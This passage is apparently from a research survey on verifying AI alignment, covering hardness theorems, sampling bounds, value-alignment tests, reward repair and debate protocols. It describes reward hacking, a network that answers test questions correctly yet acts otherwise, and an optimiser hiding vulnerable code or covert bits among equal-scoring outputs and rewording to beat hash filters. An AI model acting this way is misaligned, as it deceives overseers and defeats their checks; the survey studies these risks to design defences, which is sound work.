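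Another theorem, that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero and so a randomly chosen network has no chance of being one, does not follow from its proof. The proof shows that a small change in the weights can reduce a network's safety margin, but a network with some margin to spare stays safe if the change is small enough. For example, let $f(x)=w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and call the network safe if its output is never negative. With $w=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always 1. Changing $w$ and $b$ by up to 0.4 each keeps the output at 0.2 or more, so the safe networks fill a region of positive area. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, a nonzero share, 0.372%, had a hazard probability of at most 1%.

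### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, so it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, so it certifies every aligned system.
- It is tractable, so its running time is at most a fixed power of the system's size.

The first theorem is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from Katz and colleagues' result if P differs from NP, and for systems that can run any program it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models of fixed size fall under the first case only.

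The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable verifier can make only finitely many queries. Agarwal considers an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same answers to all these queries. The verifier must reach the same verdict on both, so it either certifies the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

This proof assumes that the verifier receives only the answers to its queries. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input, and measures the verifier's running time against the number of parameters. A verifier that can read the parameters can distinguish two systems that answer every query identically.

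In Agarwal's example, a system has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if $\theta\le0.05$. Agarwal notes that the systems with $\theta=0.04$ and $\theta=0.06$ agree on every input outside the interval between those numbers, and concludes that no finite set of queries outside it can tell them apart. But a verifier that reads $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast even though there are infinitely many inputs.

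Even without access to $\theta$, a verifier that knows the standard can query the input 0.05. Every system with $\theta<0.05$ answers 1 and every system with $\theta>0.05$ answers 0, so the verifier is wrong only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.05, where it rejects an aligned system. Agarwal's lower bound on how many aligned systems a verifier must reject avoids this test by moving the standard after the verifier has chosen its queries.

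Agarwal also claims that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. This is false for the linear conditions in the first theorem when the verifier has access to the weights. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could read the weights of any ReLU network and decide whether any of its infinitely many inputs breaks the condition.

The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, because it follows from the first theorem alone. The second theorem still applies to outsiders who can only query a model, as long as the possible models include some that pass every query but misbehave on other inputs. The claim that a developer with full access faces two independent barriers does not hold.

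Agarwal also tried to verify that a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units outputs at least 0.5 over a square of inputs. Interval bounds proved this for up to 49% of the square but were inconclusive at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the experiment shows that interval bounds are loose. A complete check would be quick, because this kind of network needs at most 529 small linear programmes.

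### Can anyone certify alignment in general?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Yao, Agarwal, and Bergsträßer and colleagues to support the broader claim that it is generally infeasible to certify that a system will meet even a precisely specified target across open-ended deployment conditions. He describes the Yao and Agarwal preprints more cautiously than Yao and Agarwal do. He cites Agarwal for the point that finite observations can't certify behaviour over unlimited inputs, and Yao only for the point that verification is coNP-complete in some settings with stringent requirements.

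Großmann concedes that these worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". He still considers worst-case analysis appropriate, because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This is reasonable for a procedure that must handle every system, but a developer needs a proof about only one system and may be able to choose an architecture that makes the proof easier, as engineers do when they keep a safety controller small. The hardness results don't rule this out, but they do mean that a developer who trains the most capable network available, without regard to verification, has no assurance that any verifier will finish.

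Current reward models and language models are far larger than the networks that exact methods can handle over wide ranges of inputs. The reward models in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier had up to 70 billion parameters. The largest grid problem that Chen and colleagues solved had 325 yes-or-no variables, which are more directly comparable to a network's units than to its parameters. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each, or about 350,000 units for each token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that makes 350 million units, roughly a million times the number of variables in the grid problem.

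The comparison is rough because difficulty also depends on the range of inputs and on the architecture. Llama's units follow a smooth curve instead of switching on and off, and its attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Fixing which units are active therefore no longer makes the network linear. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for transformers, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful. Chen and colleagues leave exact checks of transformers to future work.

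A faster verifier would still need a condition to check. For a reward model, the condition could be that adding a certain flattering phrase to a response never raises its score by more than 0.1. Checking that the scores are right would require the correct score for every response, and developers use a reward model because they can't supply those scores.

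## What can be checked when a full proof is out of reach?

Developers who can't prove that a network meets its specification on every input can still test it on a random sample. If the network fails each independent trial with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so if no failures occur, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

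### What a clean test covers

The bound assumes nothing about the network, and a larger network doesn't need a larger sample. But a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million requests, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials. Somebody also has to recognise each failure, which is hard when nobody can judge whether an output meets the target.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to forecast risk over many more queries. They estimated the probability that each query produces a bad response, even if none appears in a single try, and found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts do not bound the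 risk, however, and across all their settings the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time.

A clean test is weak evidence about a system that has changed since. By the earlier argument about best-of-$n$, applying best-of-100 after the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 10%. Repeated testing also weakens the result. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials, so if a team trains 20 such models and tests each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

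The inputs can change too. Suppose a model fails on every request in an unusual file format, and one test request in 2,000 uses that format. The model has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If a new customer then sends a fifth of all requests in that format, the failure rate rises to 20%. The forecasts have the same weakness because they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

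### A short test for an agent's values

Sampling takes many trials because it assumes no connection between one answer and another. With strong assumptions, a few questions can be enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (*Value Alignment Verification*, 2020) compare their method to a driving test. They assume that a robot always takes the best actions for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. The tester knows their own weights but not the robot's.

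Take a delivery robot with two features, minutes and broken items. The tester subtracts 1 for each minute and 50 for each breakage.

| Route | Minutes | Breakages | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fast | 5 | 1 | −55 |
| Slow | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| Clumsy | 20 | 1 | −70 |

Suppose the robot scores each route by subtracting $a$ for each minute and $b$ for each breakage. If it prefers the careful route to the slow one, then $a>0$. If it also prefers the careful route to the fast one, then $b>5a$. These two inequalities imply that it prefers the careful route to the clumsy one, so the tester doesn't have to ask about that pair. The tester can therefore verify the robot's choice from two answers, without knowing its exact weights.

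The tester compares every best action in each state with every worse one. Each comparison gives a linear inequality on the robot's weights, and a linear programme removes the redundant ones. Brown and colleagues prove that if the robot's weights satisfy the remaining inequalities, every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the tester's. This is the claim about every near-optimal solution, with the robot's reward as the proxy and the tolerance set to zero. In a small grid world with a goal and some water, two questions about preferred paths were enough for this test.

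Asking the robot what it would do in each state can't give the same guarantee, because a robot that is indifferent between two actions may choose differently next time. The preferences also have to be strict, because a robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all routes and might take any of them.

Without the assumption about shared features, a bad robot can pass the test. Suppose the delivery robot also values charging its battery, and a fifth route takes 40 minutes, breaks nothing and passes a charger. The robot answers both questions correctly, since neither involves a charger, and then takes the 40-minute route. The test also assumes that the answers reflect the reward the robot acts on, but a neural network could learn to answer questions about routes correctly and still drive differently.

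Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complicated functions learned by a neural network, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test. This lets the test cover many more reward functions, but the tester still needs evidence that the robot's reward depends on nothing else. In a driving simulator, their best tests were 100% accurate when a program simulated the human preferences, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

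Another theorem doesn't require a linear reward. It shows that two specially built environments are enough to check a rational agent in every environment with the same states and reward. However, each test requires the agent's entire optimal policy in one of those two environments.

### Optimise, inspect and repair

Designers can also let the optimiser find the proxy's mistakes. They train a policy on the proxy, look at what it does, correct the proxy and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process. It keeps the designers' original reward and adds a learned correction $g$, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

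1. Train a policy on the original reward plus $g$.
2. Record some of its behaviour and some behaviour of a reference policy.
3. Ask people which behaviour they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit $g$ to all the preferences collected so far.

A misranked pair doesn't show whether the proxy overrates one behaviour or underrates the other. The method initially tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour, and it discourages changes where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. In the traffic task described earlier, where autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, it would lower the reward for blocking and leave most of the original reward unchanged. Both tendencies fade over the rounds, in case the original reward has other kinds of error.

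For one version of the algorithm, total regret over $T$ rounds provably grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 makes that bound ten times smaller. The proof assumes that the true return is linear in known features and that people choose according to the standard preference model. It also requires that, when the usual comparisons don't provide enough information, the algorithm explores policies that might still be optimal. Even if these conditions hold, low average regret doesn't identify which round produced a good policy.

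The version in the experiments leaves out this extra exploration, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it. Its guarantee is weaker. If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, this is because the correction would have changed the optimiser's choice if people still preferred the reference policy's behaviour. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on regret, comparisons between all the behaviours of the two policies, and a repaired reward that agrees with every comparison.

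The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world tasks, with preferences simulated from the true reward. After two corrections, the method did better than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy. The final policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. But when the experimenters optimised the repaired glucose reward for longer than they had during the repairs, performance eventually got worse. The repairs had corrected the errors that earlier policies exploited, but stronger optimisation could still exploit others.

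The same thing can happen with only three options. If the optimiser returns b, which has a proxy score of 0.98 but a target value of 0.10, the designers see the problem and lower b's proxy score. If it returns a, they see a good solution and stop, so b's proxy score stays the same.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no violations of the specification, there may be none, or the search may have missed them. Suppose designers think there is a 50% chance that some near-optimal solution violates the specification. If their search would find an existing violation 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. Designers can plant known violations to measure how often the search finds them, but the result may not apply to other kinds of violation.

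A search can fail even when the thing sought exists and would be easy to check once found. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two large random primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find a factor. Someone trying to refute the claim that the number is prime could search for a factor for years without success.

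If a random sample of inputs shows no failures, we can put an upper limit on how common failures are among the inputs it represents. A targeted search that finds no failures gives no such limit unless we know how likely the search is to find a failure that exists.

### Choosing among equal scores

Even a good inspection process may miss harm that an AI system spreads over many tasks by how it chooses among correct solutions. This is the exploitable search problem mentioned earlier. Suppose 1,000 programs get the same score and one of them contains a hidden vulnerability. A uniform random draw picks that program 0.1% of the time, while an optimiser with a hidden preference for it picks it every time without changing the score. Over 100 similar tasks, random draws have about a 10% chance of including at least one vulnerable program, while the optimiser delivers 100 of them.

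Pfau and Irving (2025) note in *Unexploitable search* that a system could also use such choices to pass on hidden information. Choosing one of 1,000 programs can convey about 10 bits, so 100 choices can convey about 1,000 bits.

The natural solution is to make the choice random, but language models don't do this well when told to. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities, and none did so reliably unaided. In a related game whose payoffs gave no reason to favour either option, one model picked the first option listed in all 1,440 replies. With an external random number generator, the models followed the stated probabilities much more closely. Designers could use the generator to draw from a list of programs, but if the untrusted system wrote the list, every program on it might be vulnerable.

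Training can reward entropy, a measure of how varied the system's outputs are. But a system could produce the same vulnerable program every time and change only the variable names, which would raise entropy without making the code safer.

Designers could also try to remove the choice with a hash function, which turns a text into a string of bits that looks random. If they accept only programs whose hash starts with 10 zero bits, about one of the 1,000 programs will pass. The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, notes that the system can easily get around this by rewording its preferred program until it passes, which takes about 1,000 attempts here. Real programs may also have thousands of bits of free choice, and finding one that passes a 1,000-bit condition would take about $2^{1000}$ attempts, even for an honest system.

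Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI players:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar score that the rule doesn't label evil.

If Alice always wrote the same program, Bob could label that one evil and win every time. With 1,000 equally good programs and unlimited computing power, Bob's best strategy is to label one at random, and Alice's is to choose one uniformly at random. She then loses 0.1% of the time. If, as Pfau and Irving also assume, every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, a uniform choice is good at least half the time.

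Real players can't compute this equilibrium, so Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. Most differences in variable names would then not matter, because no short prompt describes them. In discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that if Bob can label insecure code evil, he can also label secure code evil, which would encourage Alice to write insecure code. A defender replied that Bob does better with narrower rules, but doubted that the game could rule out nearly all harmful outputs in a case like code with backdoors. The players might also cooperate if they share a harmful goal. Pfau and Irving say it is unclear how well the game works with limited computing power and data, and their proposal includes no experiments.

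### Proofs supplied by the solver

Designers can ask the system that produced a solution to prove that the solution is acceptable. The system finds the proof, which is the hard part, and a small program checks it. The multiplier 40 in the example with options a, b and c was such a proof.

Proving that every near-optimal solution passes means ruling out every bad one, and there may be no short proof of this. If the system doesn't supply a proof, the designers can't tell whether the claim is false or just hard to prove. Rejecting everything without a proof is safe, but it also rejects some good solutions.

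Interactive proofs let the checker ask questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true. Suppose a powerful system claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such pair. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels, shows the system the result and asks which network was picked. The system can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

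Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker can verify any claim in this way if a computer could settle it with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes the general check on every near-optimal solution. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computing power.

### Debate

Debate uses a second AI system to find flaws in the first one's argument. Suppose one system claims that a computation of 1,024 steps gives a certain result. It states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and its opponent says which half contains an error. They split that half the same way. After ten rounds, one step is left, which a human judge can check.

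This works only if the opponent can locate the error. In the factoring example, a dishonest debater could argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so the dishonest debater will probably win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier task in prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is. Alice then has to bet on which probability is wrong and in which direction. If the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, and Alice's subclaims are about that factor, Bob can assign a probability of 90% to each subclaim and zero to the main claim. If Alice bets that one of the 90% figures is too low, she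 gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so her average gain is zero.

The same strategy can hurt an honest prover. If the number is prime, Bob can still give each subclaim 90% and the main claim zero. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but Alice can point only to errors of 0.1. The protocol therefore needs arguments that are less sensitive to errors in individual subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has $\rho=10$. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most of 600 studies support a drug, and 400 of them do. Removing the majority means overturning 100 of those 400, a quarter, so $\rho=4$.

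Only the guarantee for honest provers requires stability. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, her expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. Whether or not the argument is stable, some estimator can limit any prover's average reward to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

The allowance $\eta$ can be as small as we like, but a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the 2026 version fixes with a new definition of stability.)

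In the proof, the estimator's size relative to the prover's grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. For $q=10$, the factor $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096, and $\eta$ has to be smaller than that, so $1/\eta^2$ adds a factor of at least 17 million. Nobody has shown that the estimator must be this large, and The Alignment Project lists reducing the overhead as an open problem. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find it.

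The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a checker with access to human judgement could verify in reasonable time. As far as anyone knows, the general check on every near-optimal solution isn't such a question, because a "yes" may have no short proof. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it can justify a way of training debaters but can't certify a particular answer.

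People judge the final subclaims, and the theorem assumes their judgements are correct. If people repeatedly make the same mistake, a debater can steer the argument towards it. Pieces of evidence can also share mistakes, as the reward models in an ensemble can, so ten studies that rely on the same dataset may be little better than one.
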